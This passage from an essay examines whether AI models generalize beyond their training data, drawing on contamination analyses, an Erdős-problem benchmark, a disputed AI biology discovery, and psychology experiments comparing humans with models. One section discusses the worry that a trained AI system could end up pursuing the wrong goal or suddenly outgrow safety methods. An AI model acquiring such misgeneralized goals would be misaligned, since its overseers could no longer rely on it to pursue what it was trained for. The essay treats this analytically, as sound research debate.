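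Even with perfect labels, a gap that grows and then shrinks doesn't have to come from memorization. Suppose that unfamiliar questions are harder, as if each were one level up. If a model's accuracy on familiar questions is 98%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 2% at the five levels, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones will be 90%, 50%, 10%, 2% and close to zero. The gap is 8, 40, 40, 8 and about 2 points. It is small at both ends because the model gets nearly everything right on the easiest questions and nearly everything wrong on the hardest. For the same reason, a more capable model's gap would be widest at a higher level.

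### Problems that nobody had solved

Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, expect that it will become nearly impossible to guarantee that test questions are new. They cite a forecast that developers will have used all public human text between 2026 and 2032, and they don't think synthetic questions will help. They propose instead testing whether a model can predict the choices of particular people. They tried this with films and music, but their test data came from two public collections of ratings and listening histories. Both collections are more than ten years old and could also be in the training data.

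Their forecast is too pessimistic, because people can still write new questions after the old text runs out. A random 40-digit multiplication is practically certain to be new, as is any question about an event after the developers collected the training data. A model also can't have copied the solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, describes a test made of such problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing the problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still open in August 2026. He selected 68 that he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt at each problem, which ends once it has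 cost $300 or lasted 72 hours.

In the results published in September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It solved one of these in all six attempts and two others in one attempt out of three. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed.

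In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company admitted it had also tried other major problems without success, but didn't say how many. Without the number of failures, the ten solutions show that AI can solve some open problems, but not how often it succeeds.

A model's failure on this test is harder to interpret than its success. To solve a problem, the model has to find a proof and write it in Lean, which can be much more work. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may therefore have had the right idea for some of the problems on which it ran out of money.

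Whether a problem is considered open also depends on what its experts have read. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers containing solutions he hadn't known about. The same could happen with the 68 problems, but it is less likely because Bloom chose ones he considered difficult and of wide interest.

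Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records all solutions, including those by people. By October 29, 2026, 17 of its 68 problems had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff (the date its training data end) later than June 2026, so none could have learned these solutions in training. For a model with a later cutoff, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before that cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This works as long as developers report the cutoff correctly.

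A cutoff sets a sharp boundary on which answers could be in a model's training data, but not on which methods could be. The models in Epoch AI's test can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, and they have presumably learned from many more. Jeremy Howard could grant that a proof is new and still call it interpolation if every step uses a known technique, but he would then have to call many proofs by human mathematicians interpolation too.

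### What the model had been told

A dispute about a discovery in biology raised the question of whether training data are the only data that matter. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of today's best-known gene-editing tools, as a repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. One of them found a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

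A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had shared their unpublished findings with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes while using it for his work. He also noticed that Claude had supported its finding with data from a 2022 experiment. His group had analysed the same data a year earlier and had shared that analysis with Claude too.

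Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any conversations with users and that its biologists had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude had recognized the pattern of repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern more than a year before.

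There is no established evidence that Claude used Mestre's work, and Mestre says he can't demonstrate that it did. He told CNN he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought more knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement suggested. They gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from but didn't publish their exact instructions. There may also have been a public source, because a company Mestre had briefly advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023, and such applications normally become public after 18 months. Claude may also have found the pattern without any of this, since scientists often make the same discovery independently.

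A search of the training files could test only some of these explanations. If Anthropic found Mestre's drafts there, that would refute its statement about user conversations. If it didn't, the scientists' instructions could still have led Claude to the answer, because a model can use information in its prompt that was never in its training data. If someone tells a learner that 68 + 57 is 125 and then asks for 68 + 57, the question doesn't test addition, even if the sum never occurred in training.

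For a claim about a discovery, the data boundary therefore has to include the instructions, the files and everything the model can look up while it works. It also has to include earlier conversations if the developer trains on them or gives the model access to them. Epoch AI reports most of this for its mathematics test, including the library the models can use. The searchable training data and full log of prompts that Mossel demands would cover this material for a discovery like Claude's.

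Even without these records, outsiders could give the same database, five enzymes and instructions to a model from a company that had never received Mestre's drafts. If that model found the repeats about as often as Claude did, we wouldn't need a leak to explain Claude's success. If it didn't, the reason might be a leak, or Claude might be better at the task. Outsiders would need the instructions, which Anthropic could publish without revealing anything about its training data.

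### Undisclosed facts and differences of degree

Whether a certain text was in a model's training data is a question of fact. Anyone can look it up for Olmo, whose training data is public, and companies can look it up for their own models. This part of the boundary can therefore be known in principle, even where companies haven't disclosed it.

Whether a test question appears in a model's training data depends on how similar a text must be to count as the same question. The data might contain a copy of the question, a translation, the same problem with other numbers, or a general explanation of the method. Similarity is a matter of degree, so the line could be drawn after any of these. Two people who draw it in different places will disagree about how much of a test is new, even if they have the same published data and make no mistakes.

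Spiesberger and colleagues mention an objection to the whole effort. Developers may not need models that cope with new kinds of tasks if they can include all common tasks in the training data, and users might then not care how much of a model's success is due to practice. The researchers accept this as a valid point but reply that people should then say openly that the test questions aren't independent of the training data. The objection also applies only to tasks common enough for developers to include.

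Researchers could measure how much each degree of similarity contributes without first agreeing on where to draw the line. They would train one model on everything, a second without copies of the test questions, a third without copies or rewordings, and a fourth without copies, rewordings or explanations of the general method. The fall in accuracy from each model to the next would show how much the success depends on the material removed at that step. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to measure the effect of single documents, training 400 small models on different selections of text.

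For a large model, even one such retraining is very expensive, and the last layer may be impossible to remove without also removing a lot of other text. Zeng and colleagues lost more than half of their documents just by removing those with mathematical symbols. If the fourth model did badly, we would have to work out whether this was because it lacked the explanations of the method or because it lacked the other text removed with them.

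## Whether the boundary of a person's experience can be drawn

People often say that humans generalize and models don't. To test this, we need to draw a boundary around a person's data as well as a model's. A person's data could be everything their senses have taken in, or it could also include what evolution built into them and what earlier generations worked out and handed down. We also can't retrain a person without one part of their schooling to see what they would then get wrong.

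### What psychologists mean by the word

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers also use the word "generalization" differently. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, distinguish three uses. Generalization can be a process, such as working out a method of addition from 2,000 examples. It can be the product of that process, here the method itself. Or it can be an operator, which means applying the method to new cases such as 72 + 15. Statistical learning theory measures how well a method works on new cases, while cognitive scientists often use the word to mean the process, which they also call abstraction.

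The uses of "generalize" can conflict. English-speaking children go through a stage of saying "goed" instead of "went". A psychologist would take this as good evidence that the child has generalized, because adults don't say "goed" and the child must have extended a rule. An examiner with an answer key would mark it as an error. Whether the child has generalized here therefore depends on whether the word refers to the process of extending a rule or to the score on this verb.

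Ilievski and colleagues write that people "seemingly generalise beyond the observed distribution" because they have common sense from evolution, experience or both. If that common sense comes from experience, a person who uses it on a new problem may not be going beyond their data.

### Counting a lifetime's input

The simplest measure of a person's input is the number of words they hear. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, cite an estimate of several million a year for a child. At 5 million a year, a 30-year-old has heard 150 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many.

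The LessWrong post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts all the senses instead. It assumes that each of the 130 million light-sensitive cells in the eyes supplies one bit ten times a second, which comes to 153 petabytes over 30 years. The other senses add less than 4% to that. At five bytes per token, the total is 31,728 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on.

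The post's author called this a high estimate, and commenters lowered it. One said that the eye discards most of what reaches it before sending anything to the brain, and suggested dividing by 1,000. Another put the capacity of the optic nerves at 1 to 10 megabits per second. The author then recalculated using 10 megabits per second, counting only vision and only waking hours.

| What counts as input | Tokens by age 30 | Compared with Llama 3 |
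|---|---|---|
| Words heard | 200 million | 75,000 times fewer |
| Optic nerves, 1 megabit per second | 16 trillion | about the same |
| All senses, divided by 1,000 | 32 trillion | twice as many |
| Optic nerves, 10 megabits per second | 157 trillion | 10 times as many |
| All sensory cells | 31,728 trillion | 2,000 times as many |

So the claim that people learn from less data than models is true by the first count and false by the last. The counts also treat five bytes from the eye as equal to a piece of a word, although a person's thousandth look at their bedroom wall teaches them almost nothing. Even an exact total wouldn't show whether the person had seen a particular case before. An adult who adds 68 and 57 may have come across that sum in a shop twenty years ago, and there would be no record of it.

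### Whether brains also succeed by dense fitting

Hasson and colleagues use the richness of this input to argue that brains work much as artificial networks do. In their view, both learn by what they call direct fit, adjusting a huge number of connections to fit a huge number of examples without discovering the rules behind the examples.

Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 adjustable weights on 10,000 points from a regular wave, all between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. The network predicted new points in this range almost perfectly, but its predictions between 5 and 15, and between −5 and −15, bore no resemblance to the wave. A second network learned to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, with 3 and 4 left out. It could continue waves of 3 and 4 cycles per second, but not of 1, 2, 5 or 6. Hasson and colleagues conclude that such learners succeed only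 in what they call the interpolation zone, the region that the training examples span. If the examples cover most of the cases a learner has to handle, it rarely has to leave this zone, so interpolation looks like extrapolation.

Hasson and colleagues use face recognition as their main evidence that people generalize as neural networks do. People know about 5,000 faces and are worse at recognizing faces from ethnic groups they seldom see. A network trained only on Western faces has the same weakness. They predict that a face-recognition network trained on 5,000 people and a few million images, instead of the usual 8 million people and 200 million images, would perform more like a human.

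This account implies that the weakness should depend on which faces a person has seen. Sangrigoli and colleagues tested this in 2005 with adults born in Korea whom European families had adopted between the ages of three and nine. Like the French participants, the adoptees recognized European faces better than East Asian ones. A rough boundary of experience is therefore enough to predict which faces people will recognize poorly.

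The account works less well for simple rules. In 1997, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel taught people a relation between two quantities using examples from a limited range. Those who had learned a straight-line relation roughly followed the line outside that range. A learner that only compares new cases with nearby old ones wouldn't do this. If a defender replied that people have seen many straight lines before, the interpolation zone would have to include everything that resembles any earlier pattern, which would make it as elastic as Jeremy Howard's training distribution. Hasson and colleagues themselves say that current direct-fit models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks.

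### Evolution as data or as machinery

One reader of the post about the 30-year-old asked whether the count should include the "pre-training" of millions of brains over millions of years. Another participant said no, comparing evolution to an engineer's search for a good network design and good learning rules. Each brain's learning parts, including the cortex, then start without any learned content. The participant contrasted these parts with the brainstem, which triggers vomiting much as a thermostat turns on the heating, and we wouldn't normally say that a thermostat knows anything.

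A third participant objected that evolution fixes the folds and main connections of the cortex so tightly that nearly everyone's visual areas extract the same features, which seemed close to pretraining. Another participant replied that a network designed for images and a plain one also learn very different things from the same data, but nobody calls choosing the design pretraining. The objector agreed that "pretraining" was the wrong word, since evolution doesn't set the strengths of individual connections.

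Arithmetic supports that concession. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each holding at most two bits. Hasson and colleagues put the number of adjustable connections in the brain at over 100 trillion, so the genome has less than one bit for every 16,000 connections. But a few bits can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of Solomonoff induction, a difference of 20 bits made addition about a million times more likely than Kripke's quus before the learner had seen any sums. If evolution gave people a bias of that kind, they would need very little data to pick the right pattern, whether we call the bias data or machinery.

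The same choice affects arguments about AI risk. In a prize-winning 2023 essay, Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI systems will undergo a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability that existing safety methods can't handle. Part of his argument concerns contraception, which some writers treat as a warning that a trained system can end up with the wrong goal, since evolution selected for having descendants. Pope answers that each person is a new learner with new data, and that nobody was ever trained to maximize descendants, so no learner has misgeneralized.

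Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that defining the learner as a single person leaves out everything evolution did. He is right, but that definition is a legitimate choice. Contraception is a failure to generalize if the learner is the whole human lineage, but not if it is a single person, because evolution isn't part of a single person's data. Neither definition is false, so anyone who compares humans with models has to say which learner they mean.

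The two also disagree about whether the rapid growth of human abilities is evidence about how AI will develop. Pope thinks culture made that growth almost certain, whether or not learning systems in general tend to improve suddenly, so it isn't evidence either way about that tendency. Mowshowitz replies that if civilization had developed slowly over millions of years, we would expect AI to develop more gradually too, so the rapid growth that did happen must be evidence for faster AI development. This follows only if a general tendency to improve suddenly would have made the rapid human growth more likely than culture alone did. We have only one human history, so nobody can measure either probability.

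### Humanity as a single learner

Culture widens the boundary further. A pupil who learns long division in a week is using a method that took many generations to develop. According to Pope, human abilities grew so fast because people began to pass on what they had learned, instead of each generation losing nearly all of it. If we count everything a person's ancestors worked out as part of that person's experience, few of the person's achievements seem to go far beyond it.

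One commenter on Howard's interview argued that people are also bad at working outside their training distribution, and gave the example of a famous problem that can be solved by combining five ideas. Hardly anyone can solve it while only three of the ideas are known, but once the fifth appears, three groups may solve it almost simultaneously. The commenter thought that we overlook this dependence on known ideas because people's experiences differ so much that what is new to one person is familiar to another.

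Simultaneous discoveries suggest that inventors depend on the ideas around them. They don't show that people fail whenever an idea is missing, because somebody had to come up with the missing idea. To make the argument testable, the commenter would have to list the ideas a group of researchers knew and predict which problems they would fail to solve.

Another commenter pointed out that humanity as a whole developed language, mathematics, science and the modern economy over thousands of years without any new training data from outside. The commenter preferred to call this process "creation" or "building", because nothing available in 30,000 BC could be extrapolated to microchips or a trip to the moon.

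People collected new data by watching the planets, smelting ores and testing engines, even though nobody handed them the answers. The argument is stronger for mathematics. Steven Byrnes, replying to Pope, imagined locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although no new information had reached them from outside. In his view, the language models of the time couldn't improve without limit in this way, but the ability isn't uniquely human, because AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had it too.

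For a learner like this, the data boundary moves as it works, because each result becomes material for the next. Comparing humanity over thousands of years with one model that can't change after training is therefore unfair. Another forum participant argued that long-term progress comes from each generation giving the next a better start, and that developers could do the same by training new models on what earlier ones found. A fair comparison would be between humanity and a long series of such models that can also run experiments.

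### Recording what a learner has seen

An experimenter can draw the boundary of an animal's experience by controlling everything it sees. Researchers have raised newborn chicks in chambers where screens show only one object, and tested whether the chicks recognized it from new angles. They can give the same views to an artificial network. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concludes from such simulations that direct fit is a workable way of learning to see. *Computational origins of shape perception* reports that networks with three, six or nine layers learned to perceive shapes from the visual experience of newborn chicks or human adults, while a network with one layer largely failed.

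These results show that a learner can acquire shape perception without innate knowledge of shapes. Chicks may still have such knowledge, because controlling what a chick sees after hatching doesn't change what it inherited.

Nobody may raise a child in such a chamber, but parents can record part of a child's life. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. They trained a network to match 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos, the network picked the matching frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of isolated objects on a white background, which looked different from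 the videos, it was right 34.7% of the time.

The recordings are all the data the network has, so the second result is a clear case of weak but real generalization to a new kind of picture. They are only a small sample of the experience of the child, who could also touch the ball, throw it and see who was looking at it. The experiment refutes the claim that learning any of these words from such input requires built-in knowledge of language, but it doesn't show how the child learned them. In 2025, Vong and Lake repeated the work with automatic transcripts and more than 500 hours of recordings from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to match words with objects.

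The BabyLM Challenge limits the number of training words instead. Its organizers estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. They invite researchers to train the best language model they can on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a harder version. In some tests, the model must choose the grammatical sentence from a pair that differs in one detail. More than 30 teams entered in 2023, and the organizers report that the winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting easy text before hard text, as parents might, but this mostly didn't help.

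The 2024 round had 31 entries. The best one combined two ways of training, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. No entry beat the organizers' own models in the competition for learning from text and images together. The organizers found that entries trained with more computing did better. A team can stay within the limit of 100 million words and still go through them hundreds of times, which no child does, so the organizers limited training to ten passes for 2025.

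The challenge can refute a claim such as "no network can learn English grammar from as many words as a child hears". However, the network's data differ from a child's. The texts include books and encyclopedia articles as well as speech, and the network has no experience of seeing or doing things. If a network fails, we can't tell whether it learns less well than a child or lacked something the child had.

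### Material that is new to both learners

Experimenters can avoid the question of past experience by testing people on invented material. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, invented a small language in which words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one, "dax fep" means three red circles and "lug fep" three blue ones. Other words alternate colours or reverse their order. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then had to produce the circles for new phrases. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples.

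GPT-4 got at most 58% right. A much smaller network that Lake and Baroni trained for the purpose did about as well as people. Its training covered 100,000 episodes, each with its own small language, so the words in the test had new meanings but the kind of task closely matched its training. On a separate benchmark, the same method failed completely when the answers were longer than those in training.

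The test isn't completely new to people either. No participant had ever learned what "fep" means, but they all knew what it is to do something three times and were used to reading from left to right. Inventing material rules out memory of the answers as an explanation of success, but leaves open how much a learner's general habits contribute.

Puzzles with a rearranged alphabet work against the solver's habit of using the usual order. In an ordinary letter puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and three GPT models similar puzzles with a rearranged alphabet printed above each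 one, and others with symbols in place of letters. People got about 75% right on average, and none of the models reached 50%. When tested separately, the models could usually say which letter came next in the new order, so they seemed to have understood the instructions.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the hard part was not seeing the analogy but counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. This is good evidence about why the model failed, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles unaided. A claim about such puzzles therefore has to specify which tools are allowed, including for people, who can count along the printed alphabet with a finger.

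Stevenson and colleagues (2024) had children aged seven to nine, adults and several models solve such puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The children and adults handled the unfamiliar lists, but the models didn't transfer to them what they could do with Latin letters. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from the results whether current models still have this weakness.

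Those studies compared learners that had acquired their skills beforehand. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared how people and models learn the same new facts. The study used made-up rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess. In one, Lincoln might be better than Einstein, Einstein better than Kennedy, and so on. The learners first saw only sentences about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and judged them true or false. The test then included the same sentences, sentences with the names reversed, and sentences about people further apart in the ranking.

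Seventy-two people went through the eight learning sentences 20 times. Han and McClelland fine-tuned three models of 67 to 70 billion parameters (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 67B) on the same sentences 75 times. The models learned the sentences perfectly, but when the names were reversed they did no better than guessing. Overall, the models scored 78.5% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 72.8% when it didn't. People scored 90.4% and 85.8% in the same two conditions.

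The figures for people leave out 18 participants who hadn't learned the original sentences well enough. If all 18 had guessed on the test, the average for the whole group would have been about 79%, compared with 76% for the models. Leaving them out makes sense for studying what learners do with facts they have learned, but not for measuring how much people in general get from 20 repetitions. The gap on reversed names is too large for the exclusion to explain, since the remaining participants did well on every type of question.

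Of the 54 participants, 37 said they had the whole ranking in mind by the time of the test, though the experimenters hadn't asked them to form one. They scored about 10 points higher than the others and answered faster. The models did better when the learning sentences were in the prompt than after fine-tuning, but they still did worse than people, even when they could reason in writing first. Llama 3.1 made almost no mistakes when the prompt contained the finished ranking, so it could use a ranking but hadn't formed one itself.

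It isn't obvious which kind of machine learning corresponds to a person learning facts for half an hour. Fine-tuning changes a model permanently, as learning changes a brain, while a prompt gives the model access to every sentence, which people don't have when they rely on memory. Han and McClelland suggest that human learning may be more like a model that stores past sentences, retrieves the relevant ones and reasons about them. They didn't test such a system, and the three models they did test are no longer among the strongest.

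### Distance instead of a boundary

The psychologist Roger Shepard (1929–2022) described generalization in a way that needs no line between old and new cases. In his sense, a learner generalizes when it responds to a new stimulus as it learned to respond to an old one. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at a green light. It will also peck at a slightly yellower light, less often at a yellow one, and hardly at all at a red one. In 1987, Shepard proposed as a universal law that the probability of the response falls exponentially with psychological distance:

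g(d) = e^(−kd).

Here d is how different the two stimuli seem to the learner, and k is a constant. If the response is half as likely at d = 1 as at d = 0, it is a quarter as likely at d = 2 and an eighth as likely at d = 3.

Shepard derived the law from what a sensible learner should expect. A bird eats a berry of a certain colour and falls ill. Other colours near it are probably harmful too, but the bird doesn't know how wide the harmful range is. If the range has length s and is equally likely to lie anywhere around the first berry, a colour at a distance d smaller than s falls inside it with probability 1 − d/s. The bird doesn't know s, so it has to average over all lengths. Let p(s) be how common ranges of length s are. A long range is more likely to have included the first berry, so each length gets the weight s × p(s). The average is then

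g(d) = ∫(s − d) p(s) ds / ∫ s p(s) ds,

where the upper integral runs over lengths greater than d and the lower one over all lengths. If short ranges are more common than long ones according to p(s) = ke^(−ks), the upper integral is e^(−kd)/k and the lower one is 1/k, so g(d) is exactly e^(−kd). Shepard showed that many other assumptions about p(s) give nearly the same curve.

The law can be disproved even though psychologists calculate the distances between stimuli from how often people confuse them. Twenty colours form 190 pairs, but placing 20 points on a flat map takes only 40 numbers, so psychologists can't choose each distance freely to fit the responses. If no map reproduces the 190 measurements with an exponential curve, the law is wrong for those colours. Shepard found that it held for colours, tones, shapes and other simple stimuli, in people and in pigeons. Marjieh and colleagues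 reported in 2024 that it also holds for natural images.

Shepard's law concerns how far a learner extends a response, whether or not that response is correct. A child who says "goed" is generalizing in Shepard's sense. Applying the law also requires a distance between stimuli, and nobody has measured the psychological distance between 17 + 28 and 68 + 57. The law therefore provides a measure of "how far" only for stimuli that people can compare directly. An experimenter could apply it to a model by teaching the model one response and recording how often it gives that response to other stimuli. The result would show whether the model extends responses as people do, but not whether the model or people are right more often.

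### Comparisons that can be tested now

"Humans generalize and models don't" is false if it means all humans and no models. Networks have added numbers longer than any in their training, and the 18 people excluded from the chess study hadn't reliably learned even the sentences they were shown. A testable version has to specify the learners and their starting state, the new material, and the target cases. "Most adults can reverse these eight sentences after learning them, but Llama 3.1 can't after being fine-tuned on them" is testable in this way, as is a similar claim about a made-up language or a rearranged alphabet. An experimenter who gives both learners the new material doesn't need to know what either had seen before.

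The same experiment can't show why one of them did better. Llama 3.1 and an American adult differ in their design, in the data they have had and in how they can use the facts they have, and any of these could explain the gap. To separate the causes, a researcher has to change one while keeping the others fixed. Developers can do this for a model by retraining it on other data. For people, researchers have to look for differences they didn't create, such as adoption into another country, growing up without schooling, or gaining sight late in childhood.

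## What a claim must state before a test can refute it

The claim that most adults can reverse eight newly learned sentences and that a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 can't is nearly complete, because it names the learners, the material and the questions. A complete generalization claim has seven parts, and leaving one out gives somebody a way to explain away the result:

1. The learner and the help it may use. GPT-4's success on rearranged-alphabet puzzles depended on whether it could run code. For a model, this part also covers the version, the number of attempts and the spending limit.
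2. The data boundary. If the claim doesn't say what the learner had been exposed to, and how similar a case must be to count as the same, a critic can call any success interpolation.
3. The target cases and how the examiner samples them. An examiner who picks questions by hand may leave out the ones the learner would get wrong, even without meaning to.
4. The respect in which the cases are new. Otherwise a learner that passes on larger numbers may get credit for coping with number words.
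5. The success threshold. Without one, a score of 60% supports the claim for one reader and sinks it for another.
6. The comparison group. The network that learned words from one child's videos picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, which looks poor until we know that guessing gives 25%.
7. The result that would count against the claim. The threshold alone doesn't settle this, because a sample score just below it may be bad luck.

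Here is a complete claim about the sums: "After training on the 2,000 sums and no other arithmetic, this network, without a calculator, will give the ordinary answer to at least 80% of the 6,400 sums in test (b) that contain a number from 60 to 99. These sums are new because no number added in training had a 6, 7, 8 or 9 in the tens place. A table of the training sums would get none of them right. We will draw 1,000 of them at random and give up the claim if the network gets 774 or fewer right."

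Some claims don't need every part of the list. "This network gets 80% of three-digit sums right" needs no data boundary, but it is a claim about ability, so a network that had memorized every three-digit sum would satisfy it. Mossel's four demands for AI discoveries mainly address the first two parts of the list.

Whoever makes the claim must fix all seven parts before the test, including how to score questions that go wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Those nine make up 7.4% of the test, so they could account for much of the lead or hide a larger one. On its *ARC-AGI-3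 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's ARC puzzles, instead counts unfinished tasks as wrong. Either rule can be fair, but a developer who chose between them after seeing the scores could choose the more flattering one.

### Severe tests

A learner can satisfy a fully stated claim on a test that is too easy to provide much evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a criterion for judging tests, most fully in her 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. So a pass is good evidence of an ability only if a learner without it would probably have failed.

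Someone who guesses on a test of 20 yes-or-no questions will get 12 or more right about 25% of the time, but 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The test is therefore weak against guessing if the pass mark is 12 and severe if it is 15.

A learner that isn't guessing can still lack the ability being tested. The learner that stores its 2,000 sums and ignores the order of the numbers gets about 60% of test (a) right, so a pass mark of 50% would rule out guessing but not this table. If the examiner removes every sum whose mirror image was in the training data, the table scores zero, and the same pass mark becomes severe. Li and Webb's prompts with reversed roles exposed a shortcut in the same way. An examiner therefore has to work out which rival explanations could produce a pass, and choose questions that a learner would fail if any of them were true.

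Popper also demanded severe tests, but he judged severity by how improbable a prediction was given what people already believed. Mayo judges it by how often the testing method would pass a false claim. An examiner can sometimes calculate that rate, as with guessing, and can sometimes measure it by giving the test to learners known to lack the ability.

Critics such as the philosopher Colin Howson object that a claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Suppose one learner in 1,000 has an ability and always passes, and 5% of the others pass by luck. About 50 learners without the ability will pass along with the one that has it, so about 2% of those that pass have the ability. Mayo replies that the 2% applies to a learner picked at random from those that pass, and doesn't measure how well the test probed the claim about a particular learner.

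Whichever side of that dispute is right, if a company tests 1,000 versions of a model and reports one that passed, the pass is almost worthless as evidence, like the best score among 1,000 coin-tossing programs. The company can fix this by testing the chosen version again on new questions, which a lucky version would pass only 5% of the time.

### How many questions a refutation takes

Suppose a developer claims a success rate of at least 80%, and the model gets 150 of 200 random questions right. For a score p on n questions, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

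p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.75 and n = 200, this gives roughly 69% to 81%. The interval includes 80%, so the result doesn't refute the claim. If the model gets 750 of 1,000 right, also 75%, the interval narrows to roughly 72% to 78%, which excludes 80%, so the result refutes the claim.

The result of the shorter test is borderline. If the true rate were exactly 80%, a score of 150 or lower would occur about 5% of the time. The interval allows a 2.5% risk of error on each side, so this score isn't low enough to refute the claim. An examiner who tested only for low scores and accepted a 5% risk on that side could just barely declare the claim refuted. Both rules are reasonable, but anyone who chooses between them after seeing the score is also choosing whether the claim is refuted.

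A short test also often fails to refute false claims. The interval lies wholly below 80% if the model gets at most 147 of 200 questions right, or at most 774 of 1,000. A model with a true rate of 75% will score that low in only about a third of 200-question tests, but in 96% of 1,000-question tests. Surviving the shorter test is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is 80% rather than 75%, though it is strong evidence that the rate isn't 60%, since a model with that rate would almost never get 148 or more right.

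Repeating a test can invalidate these calculations. A model with a true rate of 75% gets at least 160 of 200 right about 6% of the time. If its developer runs ten such tests and publishes only the best score, the chance that the published score is at least 80% rises to about 45%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this kind of practice "benchmaxxing", which they describe as re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves.

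Readers can't do this arithmetic without the number of questions. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and later as 4.2% again. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's documentation of the test didn't even include the number of questions. If there were 200, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so both figures could come from different runs of the same model. If there were 10,000, the margin is 0.4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

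### One experiment for Howard and his opponents

Jeremy Howard's claim that language models can't extrapolate outside their training distribution lacks most of the seven parts. The opposite claim, that they can, is no better, because a single lucky success would make it true. Both sides could agree on an experiment in software design, where Howard says models do badly when there is little precedent.

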